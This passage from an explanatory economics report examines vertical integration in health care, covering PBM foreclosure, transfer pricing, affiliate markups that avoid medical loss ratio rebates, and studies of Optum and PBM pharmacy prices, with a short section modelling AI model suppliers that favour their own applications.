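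Without the rules, the cable owners denied rivals the channel in four of the 26 cases, and in the other 22 the rivals paid 18 percent more for it on average. The owners tended to deny access where they served more than about 85 percent of the households they could reach. Integration still produced an average gain of $0.38 to $0.39 per household per month, though in the four cases where the owners denied access, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

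This is good evidence that integration can help consumers on balance, even with some foreclosure. The figure of four denials is cautious because it comes from the lowest estimate of how much weight channels give to harming their owners' rivals. The simulations also leave out investment, and so any long-run damage if satellite companies became weaker competitors. Health care differs mainly in that a patient with a flat copay sees almost none of the price of care, while a television subscriber sees the whole monthly price and can cancel.

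### A PBM merger and rival drug plans

Alpert and colleagues looked for foreclosure among PBMs in Medicare Part D, where people can buy drug coverage separately. In 2015 UnitedHealth bought Catamaran, a PBM with about 20 percent of that market and the last major one that no insurer owned. Some insurers without their own PBM already used a competitor's. Others used Catamaran, and the merger made them dependent on a competitor too.

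The researchers compared premiums at these insurers with premiums at insurers that had their own PBM, before and after the merger. The gap widened by $23 a month, or 43 percent of the average premium of $53. They also broke the increase down by type of insurer.

| Insurers without their own PBM | Increase in monthly premium |
| --- | --- |
| All | $23 |
| Former Catamaran clients | $16 |
| Clients of another competitor's PBM | $32 |
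| Insurers that changed PBM | $19 |
| Insurers that kept the same PBM | $33 |

Premiums rose most at insurers whose PBM hadn't changed owners. Those insurers had lost the option of moving to Catamaran, which could explain the increase, since the ability to leave kept service good in the claims example above. The smaller increase at insurers that did change PBM fits this explanation.

Premiums also rose more at smaller insurers, so anything else that raised small insurers' costs after 2015 could also explain the pattern. And premiums are only indirect evidence of what a PBM charges. Alpert and colleagues themselves say the result implies "potential input foreclosure". A direct test would compare the fees and rebates in the PBMs' contracts before and after the merger.

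They found no sign that integration made coverage cheaper for UnitedHealth's own members. Premiums in its plans followed the same trend as those of other insurers with their own PBMs. This comparison can't detect savings that all the integrated insurers shared, and their premiums did fall by 5 percent between 2010 and 2018. Premiums at plans that used a competitor's PBM rose by 78 percent over the same period. On this evidence, the harm to rivals' members looks considerably larger than any savings for the owners' members.

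By 2018, insurers with their own PBMs had about 80 percent of the market, up from 30 percent in 2010. A new independent PBM would have had few members left to compete for, so customer foreclosure had made input foreclosure easier.

### AI companies that compete with their customers

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell software developers access to their language models and also sell applications that compete with what those developers build. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when such a supplier gains by giving rivals slower or less reliable service than it gives itself.

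In his model, customers judge an application by a mix of the supplier's service quality, q, and the developer's own work, and α is the share that comes from the supplier. The supplier's own application has a market share sᵤ, and the supplier earns a margin m on each of its customers. Each rival has a market share s and pays a price p for access.

Improving its own service slightly brings the supplier αmsᵤ(1 − sᵤ) in profit from new customers. Improving a rival's service has two effects. The supplier loses αmsᵤs as some of its customers move to the rival, but it gains pρη/q in access fees because the rival is more likely to stay. Here ρ is the probability that the rival is in the market, and η is the percentage by which that probability rises when service quality improves by 1 percent. Better service also costs more to provide, at a rate that depends on a constant γ. At the most profitable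 levels of service, the supplier treats itself better than its rivals if

αmsᵤ(1 − sᵤ + s) > pρη/q

The left side is what the supplier earns from the customers it attracts by giving its own application better service and the rival worse service. The right side is the access revenue it would gain from serving the rival better. The gap in service equals the left side minus the right side, all divided by γ. The gap grows when the supplier's own application is more profitable or when quality depends more on the supplier, and shrinks when access is expensive or rivals leave easily. The PBM example has the same tradeoff, between the $50 margin and the $4 fee.

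Meeting the condition doesn't prove sabotage. The part with 1 − sᵤ is the ordinary reward for improving one's own product, and only the part with s comes from holding a rival back. If the supplier has 40 percent of the market and the rival 5 percent, the second part is less than a tenth of the left side.

The model has only one supplier, although Besanson counts three major ones selling to businesses in April 2026. He partly allows for this by letting η include rivals that move to another supplier, but he doesn't model how the suppliers compete. He also notes that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate. Microsoft, for example, added Anthropic's models to its Copilot assistant alongside OpenAI's, a decision he attributes to competition and regulatory scrutiny.

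Besanson applies the model to real companies, but he sets several of the values by judgment and presents the results as a rough ranking of risk. Google ranks highest, with a service gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's consumer business has a gap of about 0.02, because the company gets around 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and would lose money by driving them away.

The figure for Google doesn't follow from the formula. Market shares can't add up to more than one, so sᵤ(1 − sᵤ + s) can't exceed 0.5. With Besanson's values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and γ = 1), the gap is at most 0.16, even before subtracting the lost access fees. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about any particular company. Besanson reports no public evidence that Anthropic favored its own coding tool, Claude Code, over rivals built on its models.

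The tradeoff doesn't depend on those numbers, and it could arise with the claim-checking software that Optum Insight sells to other health plans. UnitedHealth would gain the most from serving those plans badly if insurance were much more profitable than the software and the plans found it hard to switch software.

### Do divisions pursue joint profit?

The 79-cent estimate suggests that parts of a merged company come close to acting as one, but departments of a single company don't always do so. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) studies an airline, not a vertical merger, whose departments jointly supply the inputs to one automated pricing system. It shows that the airline's prices are far from what a single rational decision-maker would choose.

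The researchers obtained the airline's internal data on 300,000 flights across 470 domestic routes, along with the code of its pricing system. One department chooses the routes and planes. Another, the pricing department, sets a menu of fares, such as $100, $200 and $300. A third, revenue management, forecasts how many people will buy at each fare. The system then calculates how many seats to offer at each fare.

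With two fares, the system saves a seat for a late buyer when the expected revenue from doing so exceeds the low fare it could collect today. If the fares are $100 and $300, it saves the seat when the estimated chance of selling it at $300 is above one in three. An inflated forecast raises that estimate, so the system offers fewer seats at the low fare and travelers see higher prices.

The departments' inputs were inconsistent. According to revenue management's own demand estimates, raising the lowest fare on the menu would have increased revenue in 98 percent of the sample. The pricing department set fares without using those estimates. In 11.7 percent of seat allocations, the system used fares that no longer matched the ones on sale.

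Revenue management analysts inflated their demand forecasts. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that 93 percent of flights started with a forecast that was too high, and the average excess ranged from 7 to 25 percent depending on the time left before departure. A manager confirmed that the analysts did this to correct for the system's tendency to set prices too low. The inflated forecasts and changes in actual demand together cut the share of flights priced too low from 98 to 38 percent.

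The researchers then simulated fixing one problem at a time on 140 routes. When the pricing department removed the fares that looked too low, revenue fell by 0.9 percent. When revenue management cut its forecasts by 25 to 75 percent, revenue fell by 0.5 to 1.3 percent. Each department's errors partly offset errors elsewhere, so an auditor who examined only the forecasts would find a large bias and could easily recommend a change that made the airline worse off.

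It isn't clear that the departments had conflicting goals. In an earlier version of the paper, Hortaçsu and colleagues wrote that they saw no sign of misaligned incentives in the airline's performance measures, though in the later version they note that they couldn't observe how the airline paid its managers. The difficulty of the problem may be enough to explain the mismatch. Common ownership gives a company a reason to coordinate its departments, but they still need the information and computing power to do it.

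Better coordination wouldn't necessarily help customers either. On a smaller set of routes, the researchers simulated the prices the airline would charge if it solved the whole problem as one decision-maker. Leisure travelers gained and business travelers lost, and total welfare, which counts both the travelers and the airline, was 11 percent lower than under the actual system. The airline would have matched its prices more closely to what each group was willing to pay. A single AI model that replaced the departments' inconsistent inputs could therefore raise the airline's revenue but leave its passengers worse off overall.

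## Transfer prices: what an internal price tells a model

The airline's departments might have made better decisions if each had known what its choices cost the others. Many companies try to supply that information with a transfer price, which one division charges another for a product or service. If the price is right, a manager who cares only about one division's profit will still choose what is best for the company, and headquarters doesn't need to know every division's business in detail.

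Transfer prices also end up in the records that models learn from. When an Optum clinic bills UnitedHealthcare for a visit, both have the same owner, so the amount on the claim partly reflects what suits that owner. If a model learns the cost of care from such claims, its estimates will partly reflect the owner's interests too.

### Hirshleifer's rule

The standard theory of how to set transfer prices goes back to Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarizes the theory as saying that the best price is the product's market price or, if it has none, the producing division's marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit.

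The manufacturer and retailer from the previous section show why. The product costs $20 to make, and a common owner can earn at most $1,600, by selling 40 units at $60. Suppose the owner runs a factory division and a retail division, and each manager maximizes that division's own profit. If the retail division pays the factory $20 a unit, its profit on Q units is (100 − Q − 20)Q, the same as the owner's profit. The retail manager therefore chooses to sell 40 units without being told to.

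Now suppose that outside buyers will take any number of units at $50, and the factory can make only 40. Each unit the retail division takes costs the company a $50 outside sale, so the right transfer price is $50. At that price, the retail manager takes 25 units and sells them at $75, the factory sells the other 15 outside, and the company earns $1,825. At a transfer price of $20, the retail manager would take all 40 units and the company would earn $1,600.

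Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) report that researchers almost all agree that the market price is the right internal price when the outside market is competitive. But when the supplier has enough power to set the outside price, that price includes a markup, and a division that has to pay it will buy too little. *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein, 2003) shows that a discount for internal buyers would then raise the company's profit. A clinic group with few local competitors could have this kind of pricing power.

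### When a division's manager sets the price

At a transfer price of $20, the factory reports no profit however well its manager runs it. If it also has fixed costs, such as rent, it reports a loss. The textbook chapter *Transfer Pricing* says that the supplying division complains about this and wants credit for at least its average cost.

Suppose headquarters lets the factory manager choose the transfer price. The manager picks $60, just as the separate manufacturer did, because that earns the factory $800. The retail division then sells 20 units at $80, and the company's total profit falls from $1,600 to $1,200. The double markup has returned even though both businesses have the same owner.

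A rule that the price must equal cost may not prevent this, because headquarters often has to rely on the factory's own figures. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* models a supplying division that calculates its own cost and gains monopoly power over the internal buyer because no one else can effectively dispute its figures. Negotiation between the divisions frequently works better, but a supplier may invest too little if it expects the buyer to bargain away the return.

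### One price with several jobs

A transfer price guides decisions and determines how much profit each manager reports. If the divisions are in different countries, it also affects the company's taxes. In Stanford's example, Ford might set a low price on engines made in Germany so that more of its profit appears in Mexico, where taxes are lower. German managers whose bonuses depend on their division's profit would have reason to object.

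These jobs can conflict. Suppose the factory's country taxes profit at 20 percent and the retail division's country taxes it at 50 percent. The tax authorities will accept any transfer price from $20 to $40, and each manager maximizes their own division's after-tax profit.

| Price used to judge managers | Price used for tax | Units sold | Company's profit after tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $20 | 40 | $800 |
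| $40 | $40 | 30 | $930 |
| $24 | $40 | 46 | $1,058 |

Using $40 for both purposes moves profit to the low-tax country, but the retail manager then sells too few units. The company does best with two prices. Baldenius and colleagues derive the one that managers should face:

TP = (1 − t)c + tp̄

Here t is the supplier's tax rate, c is its marginal cost, and p̄ is the acceptable tax price that saves the company the most tax. In the example, the formula gives 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $40 = $24.

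Keeping separate prices for managers and tax authorities is called keeping two sets of books. No law requires the two prices to match, though the name sounds like fraud. Baldenius and colleagues cite a 1999 report in which 77 percent of a "best practices" group of large companies kept two sets, compared with 25 percent of companies outside the group. Most multinationals seemed to prefer a single set because it was simpler and a second price could become evidence in a tax dispute.

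### How a markup defeats the medical loss ratio

An American health company can have a reason to distort its internal prices even if all its divisions pay the same tax rate. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and must spend at least 85 percent, or $850 million, on care. At outside clinics' prices, its members' care costs $780 million, so it must pay back the $70 million difference. Its parent company also owns some of the clinics that treat these members, and can avoid the rebate by having those clinics charge the insurer $70 million more for the same care.

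| $ million | Outside prices | Owned clinics charge 70 more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premiums | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded spending on care | 780 | 850 |
| Rebate | 70 | 0 |
| Left with the insurer | 150 | 150 |
| Extra income for the clinics | 0 | 70 |
| Left with the parent, before overhead | 150 | 220 |

The insurer looks equally profitable in both cases. The parent gains exactly what the customers would have received as a rebate.

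Raising the markup above $70 million would only move profit from the insurer to the clinics. An insurer that already spent $850 million at outside prices would gain nothing from a markup. So the theory predicts inflated prices mainly at insurers that would otherwise fall below the minimum or risk doing so.

The rule also gives the parent a reason to send more patients to its own clinics. If the clinics provide $140 million of the care, they have to raise prices by 50 percent to absorb the $70 million, but if they provide $350 million, they need only a 20 percent increase, which is easier to defend. Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses* identifies the incentives both to inflate the price and to buy more from affiliates.

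*Profit Regulation and Strategic Transfer Pricing by Vertically Integrated Firms* (Kakani, Yde and colleagues, 2026) tests the theory on Medicare's drug plans, which became subject to the 85 percent minimum in 2014. It uses claims from 2010 to 2016 for a fifth of the program's members to study seven companies that owned both insurers and pharmacies. It compares prices for the same drug under the same plan at the company's own pharmacies and at other pharmacies.

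The two sets of prices moved together until 2013, when the government published the detailed rules. After the minimum took effect, prices at owned pharmacies rose 9.5 percent relative to prices at other pharmacies. The increase was 17.8 percent in plans that spent less than 90 percent of premiums on care in 2014, and 2.9 percent in the others. Better service at the owned pharmacies would not easily explain that difference. The researchers had to sort plans by their 2014 spending ratios, which the higher prices had already raised. This would tend to hide the pattern, because it would move some of the plans with the largest increases into the group above the 90 percent line.

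The higher prices added about $1.2 billion to drug spending over three years. That was only about 2 percent of what the insurers spent at their own pharmacies, partly because few plans were near the minimum. About a quarter of the $1.2 billion came from outside the companies. Medicare paid $259 million, mostly because it reimbursed insurers for much of the cost of patients with very high drug spending. Patients paid $22 million and drug manufacturers $21 million.

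Owning clinics and pharmacies doesn't always let an insurer escape the rule. The Center for American Progress' *Medical Loss Ratio Reform Can Help Curb Corporate Power* reports that since 2020 the government has barred eight Medicare plans, four of them UnitedHealthcare's, from enrolling new members because they missed the minimum medical loss ratio three years in a row.

### The same records, opposite advice

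Suppose the insurer in the example builds a model to suggest where its members should go for a routine visit. An independent clinic charges the insurer $100. The parent's own clinic spends $70 on the visit but charges $150, because the parent has raised its prices to avoid the rebate. The two clinics are equally good, and the patient pays nothing at either.

| What the model counts as the cost of a visit | Owned clinic | Independent clinic | Advice |
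| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The amount on the insurer's claim | $150 | $100 | Independent |
| What the group spends to provide or buy the visit | $70 | $100 | Owned |
| What the group spends, minus the rebate it avoids | −$80 | $0 | Owned |

As with the two pharmacies earlier, the advice depends on which cost is in the data. A model will treat the owned clinic as expensive if it is trained on paid claims and as cheap if it is trained on joint profit.

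The last measure applies only while the insurer is below the minimum, when each extra dollar of recorded care reduces the rebate by a dollar. A $100 visit to the independent clinic then costs the group nothing, because the rebate falls by the same amount. A visit to its own clinic costs the group $70 but reduces the rebate by $150, for a net gain of $80. The rule therefore raises the owned clinic's advantage from $30 to $80, and the whole increase comes from the $50 markup.

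The parent now has its own two-books problem. The high price helps it satisfy the regulator, but a routing model that learns from the same price will send patients elsewhere. The parent could train the model on its internal accounts instead, or tell staff to override the model's suggestions. An auditor would need to know which set of prices the model learned from, and couldn't tell that from the model's accuracy.

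A low transfer price can also favor the owner even if the model treats all clinics alike. If the owned clinic charged $90, a model trained on paid claims would recommend it, and would recommend an outside clinic at $90 just as readily. A test that changed only the name of the clinic's owner would find no favoritism. But if the parent chose $90 to attract referrals, its interest would still have influenced the recommendation through the price.

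Transfer prices can also distort predictions about patients. The Optum tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used future spending as a stand-in for medical need. In such a model, four visits at the owned clinic's price of $150 count as much as six visits at $100 elsewhere, so a patient of the owned clinic would look sicker than a patient with the same number of visits elsewhere. If the parent raised its prices partway through the period covered by the training data, the model could treat the higher spending as a decline in patients' health.

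### The arm's-length standard

Tax authorities have long dealt with prices companies charge themselves. Their main tool is the arm's-length price, the price unrelated parties would agree on for the same thing. The US tax regulation *Allocation of income and deductions among taxpayers*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), applies this standard to every transaction between businesses under common control. If its internal price doesn't meet the standard, a company may use a different one on its tax return, provided it files on time.

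The regulation relies on comparable transactions because "identical transactions can rarely be located". The comparison must account for what each side does, the contract terms, who bears the risks, economic conditions, and the product or service. No method automatically takes priority, and the company must use whichever gives the most reliable answer in its circumstances.

In one of the regulation's examples, a subsidiary sells a product to outsiders for $100 a unit, with a 2 percent discount on orders of 20 and a 5 percent discount on orders of 100. If its parent orders 60 units at a time, a 3.5 percent discount is reasonable. If the parent orders 1,000, the published discounts are no longer enough to set the price, and the company needs a proper economic analysis. Large insurers have the same difficulty because they may buy far more from their own businesses than any outsider does.

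With good records, outsiders can detect differences between internal and arm's-length prices. Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006), in *Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms*, compared the prices that the same American exporter charged related and unrelated customers for the same product, in the same month and destination country. Unrelated customers paid substantially more. The gap was larger for exports to countries with low corporate taxes, which is what tax avoidance would produce. It was also larger for differentiated goods than for commodities. This may be because companies have more freedom to manipulate the prices of differentiated goods, but it may also be because differentiated goods in the same product category can be different products.

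Medical care is closer to a differentiated good. Two clinics can bill for the same kind of visit while one doctor spends ten minutes with the patient and the other spends thirty. For doctors and hospitals, Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules* proposes using Medicare's fees as the benchmark, since private Medicare plans typically pay close to those fees. The Center for American Progress would exclude anything paid above that benchmark from the loss ratio, so if a plan paid its own doctor $250 for a service that Medicare prices at $100, only $100 would count as care. The plan would no longer gain from the markup, but it could still gain by sending patients to its own clinics at the benchmark price.

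Medicare has no fee schedule for PBM services. An outside contract could serve as a comparison, but some PBMs have few outside clients. Frank and Peterson infer that Humana's PBM works almost entirely for Humana's own insurance business. For such cases, Brookings suggests that the government and the company agree on a pricing method in advance, as tax authorities do with some multinationals.

The current loss-ratio rules include no arm's-length test, as the think tank FREOPP points out. Outsiders usually can't see the internal prices, though Arnold and Fulton's *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (2025) estimates some from data that insurers must publish. On July 15, 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee voted down an amendment that would have made Medicare Advantage plans disclose their payments to affiliates (*Votes of the Committee*, 2026). The amendment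 also covered brokers' pay and penalties for poor data, so the vote doesn't show how members felt about affiliate payments alone. The committee approved the underlying bill on loss-ratio reporting 42 to 0 the same day.

### From prices to weights

A transfer price and an implicit weight can have exactly the same effect on a decision. Suppose the retail division pays the factory a price w for a product that costs c to make, and its manager gives the factory's profit a weight of λ. The manager will act as if each unit cost

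w − λ(w − c)

With w = $60, c = $20 and λ = 0.79, the weight that Crawford and colleagues estimated for cable companies, this comes to $28.40. A manager who paid $28.40 and cared nothing about the factory would make the same choice. A company can therefore change its behavior through either the price or the weight. If a regulator forced the price back to $60, the company could keep making the same decisions by building a weight of 0.79 into its software.

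The implicit weight is much harder to check than a transfer price. A transfer price normally appears in the accounts with a date, a payer and a recipient, so an auditor has something to compare even if the price is misleading. Companies usually don't record implicit weights, and a weight may differ from one kind of patient to another.

An arm's-length weight is also less clearly defined. An independent insurer has no direct reason to count a clinic's profit, which suggests a weight of zero. But with a weight of zero, the integrated company in the manufacturer example would charge customers $80 instead of $60. Tax law mostly avoids this problem because it corrects a company's reported income and leaves the company free to coordinate its divisions. A rule that made an insurer's software ignore the profits of its owner's clinics could prevent some self-dealing, but it could also stop the software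 from recommending the nurse calls that kept patients out of the hospital.

The standard also doesn't provide a benchmark for the patient's interests. An independent insurer's model may also give too little weight to a patient's health, since the insurer pays for the treatment and another company may be insuring the patient by the time the benefits appear. If an integrated insurer's model approved the same treatments as an independent insurer's, that would be evidence that ownership made no difference, but both models could still be refusing care that patients need.

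## What insurers pay the businesses they own

Frank and Peterson report that Optum Health, UnitedHealth's clinic division, received $63.6 billion from other parts of the group in 2025. If all of that paid for care, a 1 percent price increase would move about $640 million a year from the insurer to the clinics. At CVS, the pharmacies and stores received $45.6 billion from related businesses, about a third of their revenue. Becker's attributed the $45.6 billion to Caremark, but Frank and Peterson put internal payments to the segment that includes Caremark at $25.8 billion, or 13.6 percent of its revenue.

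These totals don't show whether an owner pays its own businesses more than it pays outsiders. To find out, researchers have compared individual internal prices with the cost of the product, with payments to outside businesses, and with what rival insurers pay. The results differ by type of care. PBMs pay their own pharmacies very high prices for some drugs, and UnitedHealthcare seems to pay Optum's doctors relatively well, but it pays Optum's surgery centers less than rival insurers do.

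### Generic drugs at the PBMs' own pharmacies

The clearest evidence of high internal prices concerns specialty generics. "Specialty" has no standard definition. It used to mean that a drug needed special handling, but now a high price can be enough. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the six largest PBMs to provide data. The FTC's *Specialty Generic Drugs* (2025), the second interim staff report from that inquiry, covers Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx from 2017 into 2022.

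Pharmacies that shared an owner with the PBM took in $10.0 billion for 51 of these drugs, which cost an estimated $2.7 billion to buy. The difference was $7.3 billion in total, and the annual amount grew from $522 million in 2017 to $2.1 billion in 2021. About two-thirds of that growth came from newly listed drugs with markups above 100 percent. In one extreme case, pharmacies could buy a month's supply of tadalafil, a pill for high blood pressure in the lungs, for about $27 in 2022. The PBMs paid their own pharmacies an average of $2,106 for it under commercial (mostly employer) plans.

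The cost estimate comes from the National Average Drug Acquisition Cost (NADAC), a government index. It uses invoices that pharmacies submit voluntarily, and most of those pharmacies are small and independent. Large pharmacies usually pay less for drugs, so the true gap was probably more than $7.3 billion.

Part of that sum pays for the pharmacies' staff, premises and shipping, which FTC staff estimated at $32 to $39 per prescription. These costs make little difference to the profit on a drug like tadalafil. After subtracting them, FTC staff calculated that the 51 drugs produced 12 percent of the operating income of the parent companies' PBM and pharmacy segments in 2021, up from 7.6 percent in 2019.

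The $7.3 billion also overstates how much the PBMs favored their own pharmacies on price, because outside pharmacies received markups too. The table shows average payments for a 30-day supply under commercial plans. The costs are approximate, calculated from the FTC's percentage markups.

| Drug | Estimated cost | Paid to outside pharmacies | Paid to the PBMs' own pharmacies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
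| Tobramycin inhaler (cystic fibrosis) | $1,380 | $2,737 | $3,315 |
| Abacavir and lamivudine (HIV) | $150 | $381 | $582 |
| Octreotide injection (a growth hormone disorder) | $550 | $639 | $759 |

On tobramycin, the PBMs' own pharmacies received about $1,935 above cost. An outside pharmacy would have received about $1,357 above cost, so the PBMs paid their own pharmacies only about $578 more. They paid their own pharmacies more on almost every drug that FTC staff examined, but the staff didn't calculate what the total bill would have been at outside pharmacies' rates, a figure that would measure favoritism in pricing much better than the amount above cost does.

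The $7.3 billion is a better measure of what the owners had to gain from choosing the pharmacy, but it is somewhat too high, because a PBM can also profit when an outside pharmacy fills the prescription. FTC staff estimated that the three PBMs kept $1.4 billion in spread on these drugs, 90 percent of it on prescriptions filled at outside pharmacies. When a group owned the pharmacy, it tended to take its profit there rather than at the PBM.

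These drugs may be a poor guide to a PBM's prices in general. The staff started with 171 specialty generics and dropped most because NADAC didn't cover them. The remaining 51 made up 91 percent of the prescriptions in the category, so they represent specialty generics well, but pharmacies dispense thousands of other drugs.

A PBM often guarantees a client a minimum average discount across a group of drugs, so if it charges too much for one drug, it may have to make up for that elsewhere. The FTC had only limited data on those adjustments. FTC staff also did not estimate what plans would have spent if doctors had prescribed the brand-name versions, which may cost more than even a heavily marked-up generic.

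The center-right think tank American Action Forum had made similar criticisms of the FTC's first report on PBMs, from July 2024. Its *FTC PBM Study* argues that the report lacked quantitative analysis and failed to consider the effects on consumers. The second report has far more data on prices, but it still doesn't estimate what plans and patients would have paid if the PBMs had owned no pharmacies. It also doesn't conclude that anyone broke the law. The FTC says the commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff publish it.

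### Which pharmacy fills the prescription

Between 2020 and 2022, the PBMs' own pharmacies filled 45 percent of the commercial prescriptions in the sample, but 72 percent of those for drugs with markups above $1,000. FTC staff say this suggests that the PBMs may be steering the most profitable prescriptions to their own pharmacies.

Causation could also run the other way. The staff measured markups at the PBMs' own pharmacies, so the companies may have set the highest prices on drugs those pharmacies already dispensed in large quantities. That would still benefit the owner, but no patient would have changed pharmacies.

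The PBMs' internal documents make steering more plausible. According to the FTC, the PBMs discussed pushing low-margin drugs out to retail pharmacies and blocking their own pharmacies from dispensing them. One PBM executive considered "sending drugs we are less profitable on into the marketplace". A company that moves a prescription because of its margin is giving weight to its owner's gain, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. The documents are the most direct evidence of this in any of these studies, though the published passages don't show whether anyone built the preference into software.

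In Medicare Part D, by contrast, outside pharmacies filled more of the prescriptions than the PBMs' own pharmacies did at every level of markup. Part D plans must accept any pharmacy that agrees to their standard terms, though they can offer lower copayments at preferred ones. The PBMs' own pharmacies still marked up 59 percent of the drugs by more than 100 percent, so the rule may limit PBMs' control over where prescriptions are filled more than it limits prices.

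### UnitedHealthcare's payments to Optum doctors

To study what doctors are paid, Arnold and Fulton used the negotiated prices that insurers must publish. Their sample has 385,434 prices for 14 services at 21,458 practices in 28 metropolitan areas, according to Becker's *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers*.

The study's 17 percent figure comes from comparing two ratios, as Healthcare Dive explains. UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62 percent more than Aetna, Cigna and Blue Cross Blue Shield plans paid them, and it paid other practices 38 percent more than those insurers did. Dividing 1.62 by 1.38 gives 1.17. News coverage often misdescribed this result as UnitedHealthcare paying Optum practices 17 percent more than other practices.

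This method rules out two innocent explanations. If Optum's doctors were better or had offices in more expensive neighborhoods, rival insurers would pay them more too. If UnitedHealthcare were generous to all practices, it would pay outside ones just as well. The remaining difference is specific to the dealings between UnitedHealthcare and Optum.

The 17 percent figure doesn't show which practices UnitedHealthcare pays more in dollars. Suppose rivals pay $100 for a visit to an independent practice and $80 for a visit to an Optum practice. At the study's ratios, UnitedHealthcare would pay the independent practice $138 and Optum about $130. Optum would be paid less, but the study's measure would still be 17 percent. So the study could be right even if UnitedHealth is also right that it "pays Optum Health consistent with other providers in the market".

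In 2024, the news outlet Stat looked at 16 Optum practices and found that UnitedHealthcare paid 13 of them more for common services than it paid other practices in the same area, according to Healthcare Dive.

In markets where UnitedHealthcare had at least 25 percent of customers, Arnold and Fulton's measure rose to 61 percent. In an interview on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*, Arnold attributes this mainly to the medical loss ratio. An insurer with little competition can more easily fall below the minimum, and paying its own doctors more helps it avoid a rebate. Arnold also considers foreclosure possible, since higher pay gives Optum practices an advantage over independent ones, but he thinks it matters less for now because Optum rarely dominates a local market.

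Bargaining could produce the same increase even if UnitedHealthcare paid Optum no more. *Insurer Size and Negotiated Hospital Prices* explains that large insurers can get discounts because they bring a provider more patients. If UnitedHealthcare, in the markets where it is strongest, bargained outside practices down to what its rivals pay, instead of 38 percent more, while its payments to Optum stayed 62 percent above its rivals', the measure would rise from 17 to 62 percent. Telling the two explanations apart would require both ratios for those markets, because the combined figure doesn't show which one changed.

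The loss ratio also can't explain a markup in self-funded plans, where any extra payment to Optum comes straight from the employer.

UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong," accused it of cherry-picking data, and said its funders, Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund, had known biases. Its best objection is that the sample is small. Only 705 of the prices were paid by UnitedHealthcare to Optum, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers*. That is about 50 per service across all 28 areas, and the 61 percent figure is based on even fewer. The researchers also caution that the result may not apply to other services.

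UnitedHealth also argued that it couldn't offer competitive plans if it really paid Optum 17 percent more. This argument is less convincing because the money stays in the group, so the markup alone doesn't force the insurer to charge higher premiums.

The study also covers only a single point in time, so it can't show whether prices changed when Optum bought a practice. The published prices don't show how often the insurer pays each one, and they are of little use for studying practices that take a monthly premium, which are an important part of Optum's business. The 17 percent figure is a reason to look at the internal contracts, but it isn't an estimate of how much money UnitedHealth moves this way.

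### Lower prices at Optum's surgery centers

A study in the September 2026 issue of Health Affairs points in the opposite direction. Researchers from Brown, Columbia, RAND and Cornell used published prices from 2023 to examine ambulatory surgery centers (ASCs), where patients have procedures without staying overnight. Optum owns about 300 of them. The study covers only the facility fee, which pays for the center itself and is separate from the doctor's fee.

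Becker's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures* gives the average fees for colonoscopy and arthroscopy, a type of joint surgery. The rivals are again Aetna, Cigna and Blue Cross Blue Shield.

| Procedure | Owner of the center | UnitedHealthcare pays | Rivals pay | UnitedHealthcare's fee as a share of rivals' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopy | Optum | $1,690 | $3,315 | 51% |
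| Colonoscopy | Others | $2,618 | $3,502 | 75% |
| Arthroscopy | Optum | $4,401 | $5,840 | 75% |
| Arthroscopy | Others | $5,463 | $7,149 | 76% |

When Arnold and Fulton's method is applied to these averages, UnitedHealthcare's relative payment for colonoscopy is 32 percent lower at Optum's centers than at other centers, but for arthroscopy it is only 1 percent lower. UnitedHealthcare pays about a quarter less than its rivals for arthroscopy wherever the patient goes, so only the colonoscopy discount is clearly specific to Optum's centers.

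Optum seems to give its sister company a discount without charging rival insurers extra. The sister company pays Optum's centers $1,690, while rivals pay them $3,315, which isn't significantly different from the $3,502 rivals pay other centers. For arthroscopy, even rivals pay less at Optum's centers than elsewhere, which the researchers suggest may reflect lower operating costs.

An owner could have good reasons for the discount. As with the factory and the retail division, an internal price close to cost helps the insurer choose what is best for the group. It also saves money for patients who pay a percentage of the bill. But the discount would be a poor way to meet the loss ratio.

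These averages may partly reflect where the centers are. *Market Landscape and Insurer-Provider Integration* (2024) finds that a dominant insurer bought surgery centers more often in areas where it already had a high share of enrollees. A simple comparison of owned and outside centers therefore also compares different markets.

### What rivals pay after Optum buys a provider

Another study, from Cornell researchers, followed 24 surgery centers before and after Optum bought them as part of a chain in 2017. It used insurance claims from 2015 to 2018 and a control group of other centers. Becker's *Optum's provider acquisitions tied to price increases for rival insurers* reports that the prices rival insurers paid the centers rose by 11 percent, or an average of $239 per procedure across seven common services. The increase appeared about two quarters after the purchase and lasted through the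 end of the study period.

Most of the increase came from doctors' fees. Optum's own doctors charged $134 more per procedure, while independent doctors' fees showed no significant change. Facility fees rose too, but that rise could be due to chance. In markets where Optum had many practices and centers close together, the total increase was more than $370. This fits a bargaining explanation, in which a rival insurer that refuses the surgery center's price may also lose access to Optum's doctors.

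The extra cost across the seven services was about $10.1 million a year. Healthcare Dive reports the researchers' larger estimate of $67 million for all services at the centers, which assumes that the other prices rose in the same way. SCA Health, the Optum company that runs the centers, objected that the study "relies on narrow datasets and limited markets". The objection is fair, since the study covers 24 centers and has less than two years of data after the purchase, but its comparison over time is a strength that Arnold and Fulton's study lacks. The data exclude UnitedHealthcare, so they don't show what the owner charged itself.

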